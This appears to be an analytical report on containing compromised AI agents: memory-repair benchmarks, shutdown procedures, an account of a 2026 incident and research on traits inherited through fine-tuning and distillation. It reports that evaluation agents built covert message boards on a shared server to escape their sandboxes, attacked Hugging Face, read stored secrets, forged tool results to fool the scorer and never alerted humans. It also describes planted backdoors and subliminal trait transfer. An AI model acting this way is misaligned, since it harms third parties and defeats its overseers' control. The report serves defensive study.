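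The agent's software has to record every memory read, claim, plan, tool call, tool result, answer and change to memory, along with the memories and earlier steps that each one used. The repair then proceeds as follows:

1. **Trace.** It finds the step that produced each faulty memory, if there is one, and follows recorded dependencies forward. A step that merely came later is not suspect.
2. **Check for other support.** It keeps an affected claim, plan or answer if at least one of its direct sources is neither faulty nor affected. The user's own request does not count.
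3. **Clean the memory.** It deletes the faulty memories. It quarantines an unsupported memory derived from them only if that memory still contains a telltale detail, such as a wrong date or number.
4. **Replay.** It reruns the unsupported steps that could affect the final answer, along with any steps they require, and always produces a new final answer.

In one test case, an agent's summary of a customer's order changed the refund window from 30 days to 45. Tracing found 21 affected items. Four of these were other memories, which the method kept because they had independent support. It deleted the bad summary, reran the step that had written it and answered correctly.

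In another case, a false memory listed one store's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended a store that was actually more expensive. Deleting the memory did not correct the recommendation, because the agent also had to call its price-comparison tool again. None of the six alternatives in the test corrected it.

The second step is the weakest part of the method. It treats every pair of sources as alternatives (a + b in the algebra for database queries), although the agent may have needed both (a·b). If a plan sets a destination and a budget, for example, the method keeps the whole plan as long as the destination has one sound source, even if the budget came from a faulty memory.

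The benchmark has 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Wang and colleagues planted four kinds of fault: false memories, outdated memories, another user's memories and inaccurate summaries. All methods ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and received the same list of faulty memories. To see whether a repair lasted, the researchers loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request.

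| Repair method | Correct after repair | Correct again on repeat | Harmless memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 41% | 33% | 0% | 4 |
| Delete memories used in the affected steps | 34% | 19% | 79% | 4 |
| Repair the steps but leave the memory alone | 61% | 40% | almost 100% | 5 |
| Have a language model plan the repair | 77% | 68% | 100% | 10 |
| Rollback repair | 85% | 63% | 100% | 6 |
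| Rollback repair, replaying nearly every step | 84% | 78% | 100% | 24 |

The percentages in the second and third columns are shares of all 150 cases. For lasting success, the paper instead reports the share of repaired cases that failed again, which was 26.6% for rollback repair and 12.1% for the plan written by a language model. Combining the figures reverses the ranking of those two methods, because rollback repair corrected more answers at first but fewer stayed correct. An operator deciding whether to release an agent should give more weight to lasting success, because the agent will keep using its memory.

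Outdated memories accounted for 25 of the 34 relapses after rollback repair. In these cases, a failed update had left the old fact in memory without adding the new one. The relapses probably happened because deleting the old fact did not restore the new one, although the agent could still find the right answer in the earlier conversation during the repair. Replaying nearly every step reduced relapses from 34 to 9 but took about four times as many model calls.

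Erasing all memory was a poor repair because it removed the facts the agent needed to answer along with every fault. A wide quarantine that ends in deletion could likewise leave an operator with clean agents that cannot do their jobs.

Rollback repair's advantage over the model-written plan varied with the model. On Gemini 3.6 Flash, their lasting success rates were almost equal, at 67% and 66% of cases. On Qwen 3.6 27B, the rates were 62% for rollback repair and 49% for the plan. Rollback repair also did best on 50 cases adapted from another memory benchmark, most of which had several false memories. It corrected 68% of answers in those cases, compared with 54% for the next best method, and only 2 of its 34 successes relapsed. Every result comes from a single run.

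The benchmark provides little evidence of how well the method quarantines derived memories. In the 150 cases, 141 of 143 candidates passed the support check, and the method quarantined none. Removing the check raised the share of correct answers from 85% to 88% but lost 1.4% of harmless memories. The method was much worse than the language model at identifying which of the agent's claims the fault had affected, scoring 0.57 to the model's 0.95 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms or misses.

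The records also rely partly on the agent's honesty. The software assigns identifiers to memories and steps, but the model lists the evidence behind each claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, notes that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. If the model doesn't cite that memory, a trace of the memory's effects may miss the action. An ordinary agent could omit the citation by accident, and an attacker could instruct a compromised agent to omit it.

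### Saving evidence before stopping an agent

All of these repairs need records that a hasty shutdown can destroy. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends automating three steps in this order:

1. Save a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials by denying its account all permissions, without deleting the account.
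3. Notify dependent workflows, so that they switch to a safe fallback instead of failing.

Responders should take the snapshot before stopping the agent, because stopping it can erase the data it was holding and its pending operations. Those operations can show which other agents it was about to expose. AWS also warns against stopping the process without revoking the agent's credentials, since someone could restart it with the same identity and permissions. Restoring a quarantined agent should require approval from more than one person.

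However, the agent can keep acting while the snapshot is under way. If a snapshot takes 30 seconds and the agent acts every 10 seconds, it could take three more actions. *SoK*, the review of attacks on agents, lists revoking credentials first and the snapshot last. An operator who can freeze an agent without erasing its memory doesn't have to choose which to do first, because a frozen agent neither acts nor changes. Otherwise, it makes sense to block payments and outgoing messages immediately, take the snapshot, and then revoke the agent's remaining access.

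### Actions that cannot be undone

Restoring an agent's memory does not retrieve an email it has sent. The operator can only compensate, for example by sending a correction or asking for a refund, and no compensation can undo the disclosure of a confidential file to a stranger. Retro compensates in a small way. If a repair changes what a user would have seen on screen, Retro emails the user the differences. If a repair changes data that the computer has already sent to another machine, Retro prompts the administrator to ignore the change, send the new data or handle it manually.

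Repair can also add to the harm by repeating actions on outside services, as happened when LangGraph returned to a checkpoint. Wang and colleagues therefore allow an action to be rerun only where the operator can reset the outside service or reverse the action, or where repeating the request has no further effect. A payment service can prevent repeated requests from having any effect by giving each payment a unique number and refusing to process the same number twice.

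In the threshold rule, easy repair lowers C, the loss from isolating a clean agent, if the operator can restore interrupted work. It also lowers H, the harm avoided by isolating a compromised agent, if the operator can undo the damage later. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which each handover passes on the compromise half the time, and assumes that repair removes nine-tenths of whichever quantity it lowers.

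| What repair makes cheaper | C | H | Threshold, C/(C + H) | Generations to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 9 | 10% | 3 |
| Restoring clean agents' work | 0.1 | 9 | 1.1% | 6 |
| Undoing compromised agents' damage | 1 | 0.9 | 53% | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 3 |

If repair lowers C and H by the same proportion, the quarantine should stay as wide as before. The case for widening it is strongest for agents that can send messages, make payments or disclose secrets, because repair lowers C for them but leaves most of H. For an agent that can only edit files with saved earlier versions, the operator has more reason to wait for evidence before quarantining it. But waiting is safe only if no other agents read those files in the meantime.

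## OpenAI's shutdown of a model family in July 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI staff decided not to stop a group of agents that had behaved suspiciously. OpenAI agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About a month after that decision, OpenAI shut down a whole family of models and the models derived from it.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes fetched software from a shared package server, where agents found ways to leave notes for each other.

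### Letting the evaluation continue

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the earliest request for help dates from May 12, when an agent in training asked whether any other agent had a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by late May some had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the internet access and saw an agent using this message board. The leaders of the later security response were unaware of the board.

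On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

OpenAI has not published their reasons. An attack is hard to recognize during a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to be attacking something. Still, stopping the test would probably have set OpenAI back little, since it could repeat the test later. Under the threshold rule, a setback that small justifies acting on fairly weak suspicion. The agents kept control of the server until their own traffic overloaded it on July 4.

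### A new server and the same model

The outage prompted a second investigation on July 5, which uncovered the agents' administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by July 6. The rebuild wiped the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a side effect. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

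On July 8, agents running on the research model started a new board on the new server. The rebuild had erased the agents' messages but had not changed the model's weights. OpenAI had trained this model while the first board existed, and training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels. In one of the training runs that produced the model, the rate of serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

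The new board does not seem to have depended on any surviving message. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents started two boards on July 8, about five hours apart, and that the agent that started the second did not know of the first. The second board became the main one.

These investigators worked for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they agreed on the scope with OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. They focused on July 7 to 13 and did not assess OpenAI's response, so the account of its containment decisions comes from OpenAI alone.

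Both the training and the tasks help explain the new board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An operator who tested a copy of the research model only on solvable tasks might have seen nothing wrong. Giving the same tasks to a checkpoint saved before the first board appeared would help show how much the later training contributed, but OpenAI has reported no such comparison.

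### How many exposed agents joined the attack

Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents used the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how to make the automated scorer accept those answers, though it would have accepted them anyway.

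The ratio of 700 to 1,200 probably understates the adoption rate, because some agents' runs ended before the attack began. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then, over 90% soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly. That is close to the highest rate in RogueHandoff-20, and it would have justified stopping every agent that had read the board.

Some agents refused to join, but none alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting one. An operator therefore cannot count on clean agents to report compromised ones.

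Stopping only the exposed agents would have been a much narrower quarantine than ending the evaluation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. OpenAI later searched the transcripts for the board's location to find these agents, and the search returned 1,196 runs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Responders who knew about the board could have closed it and stopped its readers with few false quarantines. They would have needed to do both, because new agents kept finding the board.

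Such a search depends on transcripts that agents may have altered. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool results that agents had forged to try to fool the scorer. The forgeries the investigators found were all small tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

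The attack slowed before OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents on the board, including some of the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended their runs but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Widening the shutdown

On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. Between then and 17:37, when responders began stopping ExploitGym, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security tools. The next day, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and over the following days it stopped much more than ExploitGym.

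| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| July 19–20 | ExploitGym, the package server in the research environment, and outside network access for research sandboxes |
| By July 23 | All known work involving the research model's family, whose weights it locked |
| July 25 | All training and inference related to the research model, and training and inference of derivative models |
| July 29 | One more checkpoint from the same family |

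(Inference means running a trained model.)

The first of these steps depended on what a run could do rather than on the model's ancestry. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then examined each workload and released those that could safely resume, much as multiphase confinement does with data.

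The family shutdown was narrower but stricter. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. The weights still exist, but Wijk and colleagues could not query the model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. Tests on a tightly isolated copy could have shown how the model behaved on other tasks and whether earlier checkpoints behaved the same way.

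OpenAI reported that it had shut down the family's workloads by July 23 but did not stop training and inference related to the research model until July 25. It did not explain what was still running between those dates.

The last checkpoint turned up on July 29, six days after the reported shutdown of the family. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) had announced that the research model was deactivated, encrypted and restricted from research access. That statement may have been correct, because it referred to the model that led the attack, and the checkpoint found the next day was a different one. But it shows that a public assurance about one model can leave out related models.

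OpenAI describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may be why it escaped notice. An operator who lists a family's members by looking for active models will tend to miss those that run rarely. Training records and an inventory of stored weights would be a better basis for the list, with traffic logs as a check. OpenAI has not said how it found the checkpoint or whether the checkpoint had done anything harmful.

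### Compromise outside the family

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to the package server. They used key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the server that anyone could read without logging in. The model belongs to the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face exploits. This is consistent with the July 19 activity, which involved a different model and targeted OpenAI's own systems.

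OpenAI does not describe this second model as a descendant of the research model, and the agents did not need shared ancestry to use the files. Shutting down only the research model's family would have left the files and these agents in place. A provenance graph could have shown the connection if the server had logged who wrote and read the files.

Leftover messages had a similar effect. After July 13, a group of agents rediscovered the main board and adopted a message-signing method that earlier agents had developed there. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this group because it fell outside the dates they were studying. In both cases, someone had to clear the shared storage and replace any keys the agents had copied, as well as stop the original agents.

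GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. One ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. The small share does not show that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were less likely to join, because the number of agents that OpenAI launched on each model is not public. If 5% of all the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, they joined at the same rate as the others.

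Other models may have learned the same habits without descending from the research model. OpenAI began training several research models in May and June, and its later review found improvised communication in the training of "some" of its models. OpenAI has not named them all or said which ones it shut down. A record of where and when each model trained could connect two models that learned from the same message board, which a family tree would not.

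### Evaluation and production settings

OpenAI reported no shutdown of the GPT-5.6 Sol service customers used. Its main argument for treating evaluation and production differently is that the test agents lacked the safeguards customers' agents have. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The test agents also lacked the production system prompt, which includes instructions to stay within bounds, and auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen.

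After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model used the production system prompt and harness, the software that runs it as an agent. In a separate check, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

If a model compromised infrastructure in 40% of evaluation runs (an invented figure), a 100-fold reduction would lower the rate to 0.4%, well below the earlier one-in-ten threshold. But a million similar runs at that rate would still produce 4,000 incidents. Most customers do not give their agents impossible hacking tasks, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower.

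There is little evidence for the reduction. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the starting rate, the number of runs, or the name of the model it tested. Researchers could not use the research model after the shutdown, so the figure may describe GPT-5.6 Sol or some other model. OpenAI's use of "could" also leaves open how large the reduction was in other conditions.

The threshold rule gives another possible reason to treat the two models differently. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model, while withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would have interrupted the work of many customers. The harm from isolating a safe model, C in the rule, was therefore much higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could reasonably have kept GPT-5.6 Sol running and locked the research model even if the two had been equally likely to misbehave.

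Production safeguards protect a model only where an operator applies them. They are a reason to keep serving customers, but they do not show that the model's weights are safe to use in an evaluation without those safeguards or as a starting point for another model.

### Delayed training

The direct effects were mostly on research, since OpenAI reported no impact on customer data or product functionality. On July 20, it shut down the container service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a sharp fall in the computing power used for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26.

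Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

Not all of the delay was due to the incident. On August 7, preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to restrict it further. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total dropped by only about 2%:

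- Let Astra-class models start with 1 unit. They lost 0.592 units, and other models gained 0.85 × 0.592 = 0.503 units.
- If 0.503 units was a 17.2% increase, the other models started with 0.503/0.172 = 2.93 units.
- The net loss was 0.592 − 0.503 = 0.089 units out of 3.93, or about 2.3%.

A quarantined model's hardware can therefore be used for other work, which lowers the cost of a false quarantine. The calculation leaves out the value of the delayed research, which may be much greater than the value of the work that replaced it. It also covers only the Astra restrictions in August, not the July shutdown, when computing power fell sharply. OpenAI has not published a separate cost for locking the research model's family or stopping its derivatives.

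### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI decides separately for each workload whether a model can run again, and under what limits on its environment, network access and prompts. ExploitGym stayed disabled, and even less risky hacking tests did not resume automatically. This approach is more selective than the July 7 restart, when OpenAI had repaired the server but had not examined the model's behavior.

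For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools. A severe alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the run continued because nobody judged that it had to stop, whereas the new rule would make pausing the default if the alert counted as severe.

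A stricter default will cause more false quarantines, but each one should cause little disruption if staff can pause and resume the evaluation. OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations by workload, task or type of agent, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Because OpenAI built this system after studying the incident, the estimate may overstate how well it would detect a different kind of attack.

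For its largest training run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and evaluations, along with tests of its safeguards. It has published no pass mark for any of these. In September, it reported that some research workloads had resumed under stronger controls while others remained paused, but it gave no update on the largest run.

### The missing tests of derivative models

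There is no public test of the derivative models that OpenAI stopped on July 25. OpenAI has not disclosed how many there were, or whether it made them by training the research model further or by training on that model's outputs. It also has not said whether any of them joined a message board or misbehaved in another way. Stopping them may have prevented harm, or it may have been entirely false quarantine.

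Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the research model had influenced models intended for release, for example by generating their training data. OpenAI stated that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face, but such a model could still have learned from the research model's outputs. OpenAI's plan for the future does include alignment tests for internal models that serve as "teachers", whose outputs train other models.

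Anyone repeating the evaluation on a derivative model would also need the original prompt. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report. Wijk and colleagues only outline the prompt, which told the agents to use one specific weakness and warned that other approaches would fail.

A useful test would be to give the research model, its derivatives, and similar but unrelated models the same impossible tasks and a simulated message board. If the derivatives joined the board no more often than the unrelated models did, OpenAI would have some reason to release them. A higher rate would suggest that the tendency had survived the further training, as some traits do in experiments. The test would have to run in a sealed environment, and OpenAI would have to unlock a copy of the research model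 for it.

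## Whether fine-tuned and distilled models inherit a compromise

OpenAI did not disclose how it made the derivative models it stopped in July. Developers mainly make such models by fine-tuning or distillation, and each method passes on a compromise differently.

In fine-tuning, a developer further trains an existing model's weights. The new model starts with any harmful tendency the old one had, so an operator needs to know whether the later training removed it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student has its own weights, so the operator needs to know whether it learned the tendency from the teacher's outputs. A model can also descend from a compromised model in both ways, for example if a developer fine-tunes a copy of the compromised model on that model's own outputs.

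### Traits carried by unrelated data

Removing harmful outputs from the training data doesn't always stop a distilled student from inheriting its teacher's traits, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls or a tendency toward harmful behavior, and had it produce unrelated data, such as number sequences or code. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student picked up the trait without ever seeing the teacher's instructions. Control students were trained on the same kind of data from a model without the trait.

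The result holds up on small open models, but unevenly. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) used 10,000 filtered examples for each trait. When the teacher's favorite politician was Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and Qwen students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

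### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues argue that this happens because the teacher and student started as copies of the same model. A simplified version of their argument uses only a little algebra.

Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ in its weights. For any given input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each weight affects the output. The student, which still has the original weights, trains to match the teacher's output. If squared error measures the mismatch, one small training step changes the student's weights by

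δ = η Jᵀ J Δ.

Here η is a positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ (J with its rows and columns swapped) converts an error in the output into changes to the weights. Multiplying the two models' changes weight by weight and adding up the results shows whether the student moved in the teacher's direction:

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input is unrelated to owls. The result is zero only if the trait doesn't change the teacher's output for that input.

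If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's, so the expression is no longer a square and can be negative. Even if they start from the same weights, the argument covers only small steps, and the student may move toward the teacher without moving far enough to show the trait.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student had different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. This made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. The signal therefore seems to depend on accidental quirks that the two models share, which would explain why people cannot see it in the data.

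However, a student can pick up a teacher's preference without a shared start. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number sequences, mostly using Pythia, a set of small research models. The table shows how often a student had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student did.

| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
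|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely have pushed any of these shares above about 4%. The runs covered many training settings, so the shares do not estimate how often ordinary distillation passes on a trait. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after prolonged training that damaged the student's language ability.

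A different starting model offers less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, rather than only from the words the teacher chose. Developers increasingly use this kind of distillation, and Tang and colleagues found that it produced transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Part of the signal is fairly easy to see, though. In one pair of models of different sizes, almost no transfer remained after the researchers excluded animal names from the comparison of probabilities.

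The method of fine-tuning also affects transfer. Many developers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so an operator should not clear a student just because its developer did not use LoRA.

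### Inherited habits in agents

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether distillation passes on a dangerous habit, deleting things when a reversible action would work. They trained a Llama model on 150 tasks where deletion was correct, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks such as listing files. They discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "purge" or named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

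In a simulated environment where its actions took effect, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs. The rate was 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions. When the instructions forbade destruction, students in nearly every group broke the rule at most 3% of the time.

An operator could mistake a side effect of distillation for an inherited compromise. In a simpler test where the agent had to commit to a plan at once, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. But a control student, whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, also did so in 16.4% of trials. Distillation had taught it to act immediately, and some of those actions were destructive. An operator therefore needs to compare a suspect derivative with both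 the original model and a clean derivative made the same way.

Derivatives made the same way can also differ widely, so finding one clean is only weak evidence that the others are. Three students that differed only in the random choices made during their creation had rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Three Qwen students that learned from a Llama teacher had rates of 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen.

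Stricter filtering did not help. Another model checked the filtered plans for any hint of destruction and removed 1 of 1,200, and the average rate afterward was 41.8%. Dang and colleagues suggest that the students may have learned something from which tasks were missing, since the original filter had removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teachers' plans but almost none of the controls'. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed to larger models whose filtered data was mostly intact.

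Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* describes two traits that passed between Gemini models without anyone planting them: doubting that the year is really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. Both appeared after researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 10,000 prompts, but not after they trained it on answers from another developer's training data. The two Gemini models had different starting weights, so Google DeepMind counts the transfer as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause. Gemini 3 Flash may instead have generalized from milder signs of the traits in the answers.

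This experiment also suggests that an operator who retrains a derivative may do better to replace suspect examples with a clean model's answers than to delete them. Dropping the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on the doubts about the year, but keeping those prompts and replacing their Gemini answers with ones from the other data removed the doubts.

### Backdoors after further training

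A backdoor is a harmful behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a planted backdoor can survive standard safety training.

More recent papers find that ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor either. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a model that had been given a backdoor and then fine-tuned to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, and the model sorted the articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor. Good performance on the new task is therefore no reason to clear a fine-tuned model.

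*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a series of tasks can make a backdoor more durable, especially when developers use methods meant to stop the model from forgetting earlier skills. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), lists an attack whose backdoor emerges only after a user fine-tunes the model, so a clean test of the parent would not show that the child is safe. The attackers in these studies wanted their backdoors to last, so a tendency that arose by accident may be easier to remove.

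Distillation can pass on a backdoor too, though in a weaker form. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained students from the same base model on number sequences the teachers generated. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never on other prompts.

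The 23.5% measures how strongly the students showed the backdoor, not the chance of inheriting it. All three students inherited it and showed it at rates from 15.0% to 38.8%. In the threshold rule, a weaker backdoor may lower the harm from leaving a derivative running, but it does not lower the probability that the derivative is compromised.

These students had learned from the teachers' probabilities. When another student learned only from the numbers a teacher chose, the backdoor first appeared after about 3.4 million examples. Dang and colleagues found that a deletion habit that depended on a trigger phrase did not transfer, but their teacher had learned it less thoroughly.

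Dubiński and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, for example by altering the board. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. But in a separate test of letter counting, a student with a different base model learned nothing, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control.

### Testing a derivative for an inherited trait

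An investigator who knows the trigger can detect even a weak backdoor quickly. If a student model answers in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contains a woman's name, 12 such prompts have a 96% chance of producing at least one French answer, assuming the prompts are independent. The student with the weakest backdoor of the three would need about 20 prompts for the same chance.

The rest of the input can matter as much as the trigger. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. The student's answers contained "wolf" 97.9% of the time with that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns that a trigger can also be a particular tool, a set of permissions or something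 built up over several turns of conversation. You therefore can't tell from a chat test how the same model will behave as an agent.

Testing only for the teacher's trait may also be too narrow. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. If the ancestor deleted files, for instance, a tester should also check whether the derivative overwrites them or closes accounts.

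Other methods involve examining the model's internals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's weights, without the training data. Hadley and Gultepe also compared students before and after training, but their success depended on how the teacher had acquired its trait. When they altered the teacher's internal activity directly, the words most strongly associated with the change in the student included the name of the teacher's preferred animal. When they only gave the teacher written instructions, those words were mostly unrelated to the animal, even though the student had learned the preference just as well. Inspection can confirm an inherited trait, but finding nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean.

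### Derivatives without reliable records

An operator can hold or test only the derivatives it can find. According to Matsuoka, a backdoor can enter through an adapter, a merge (which combines the weights of several models) or a quantized copy (which stores the weights less precisely). Third parties can make and publish all of these, and they may not say where the weights came from.

Published records can also be wrong. Some models in PolyPythia, a set of research models, were described as having different random starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that the starting weights were the same and had to train replacements. Anyone who relied on the published description to judge whether two of these models shared starting weights would have been misled.

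If the weights are available, comparing them can reveal descent by fine-tuning. LoRA changes each table of weights from W₀ to

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are the two small tables that make up the adapter, r is the adapter's rank and α sets its strength. Subtracting the original weights leaves only (α/r)BA, which has rank r or less. This means that r independent patterns are enough to build the whole table of differences. If r is 8 and the table has thousands of rows, such a simple difference is very unlikely between unrelated models. The comparison is less clear-cut after a merge or after training that changed all the weights. It cannot detect distillation into a model with a different base.

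To detect distillation, an investigator might try to identify the model that produced the training data. Researchers score such tests from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). When van der Weijden and colleagues tried to separate a biased teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones, the test scored 0.53. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, a test based on word choice alone scored 1 at separating the biased teacher's plans from the original model's. But harmless teachers trained in the same format wrote in the same terse style, and tests to distinguish the biased teacher's phrasing from theirs scored 0.85 to 0.88. An investigator can thus establish that a fine-tuned model wrote the data without establishing that the model was compromised.

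As with a detector of infected agents, even an accurate test of descent can flag more unrelated models than derivatives in a large public repository where derivatives are rare. Flagged models would need a closer comparison with the ancestor before anyone stopped them permanently.

### Which derivatives to hold

Exact and quantized copies of a compromised model should count as the same model. Models fine-tuned from it or merged with it deserve suspicion by default, however many rounds of training separate them from it, because ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to remove a compromise.

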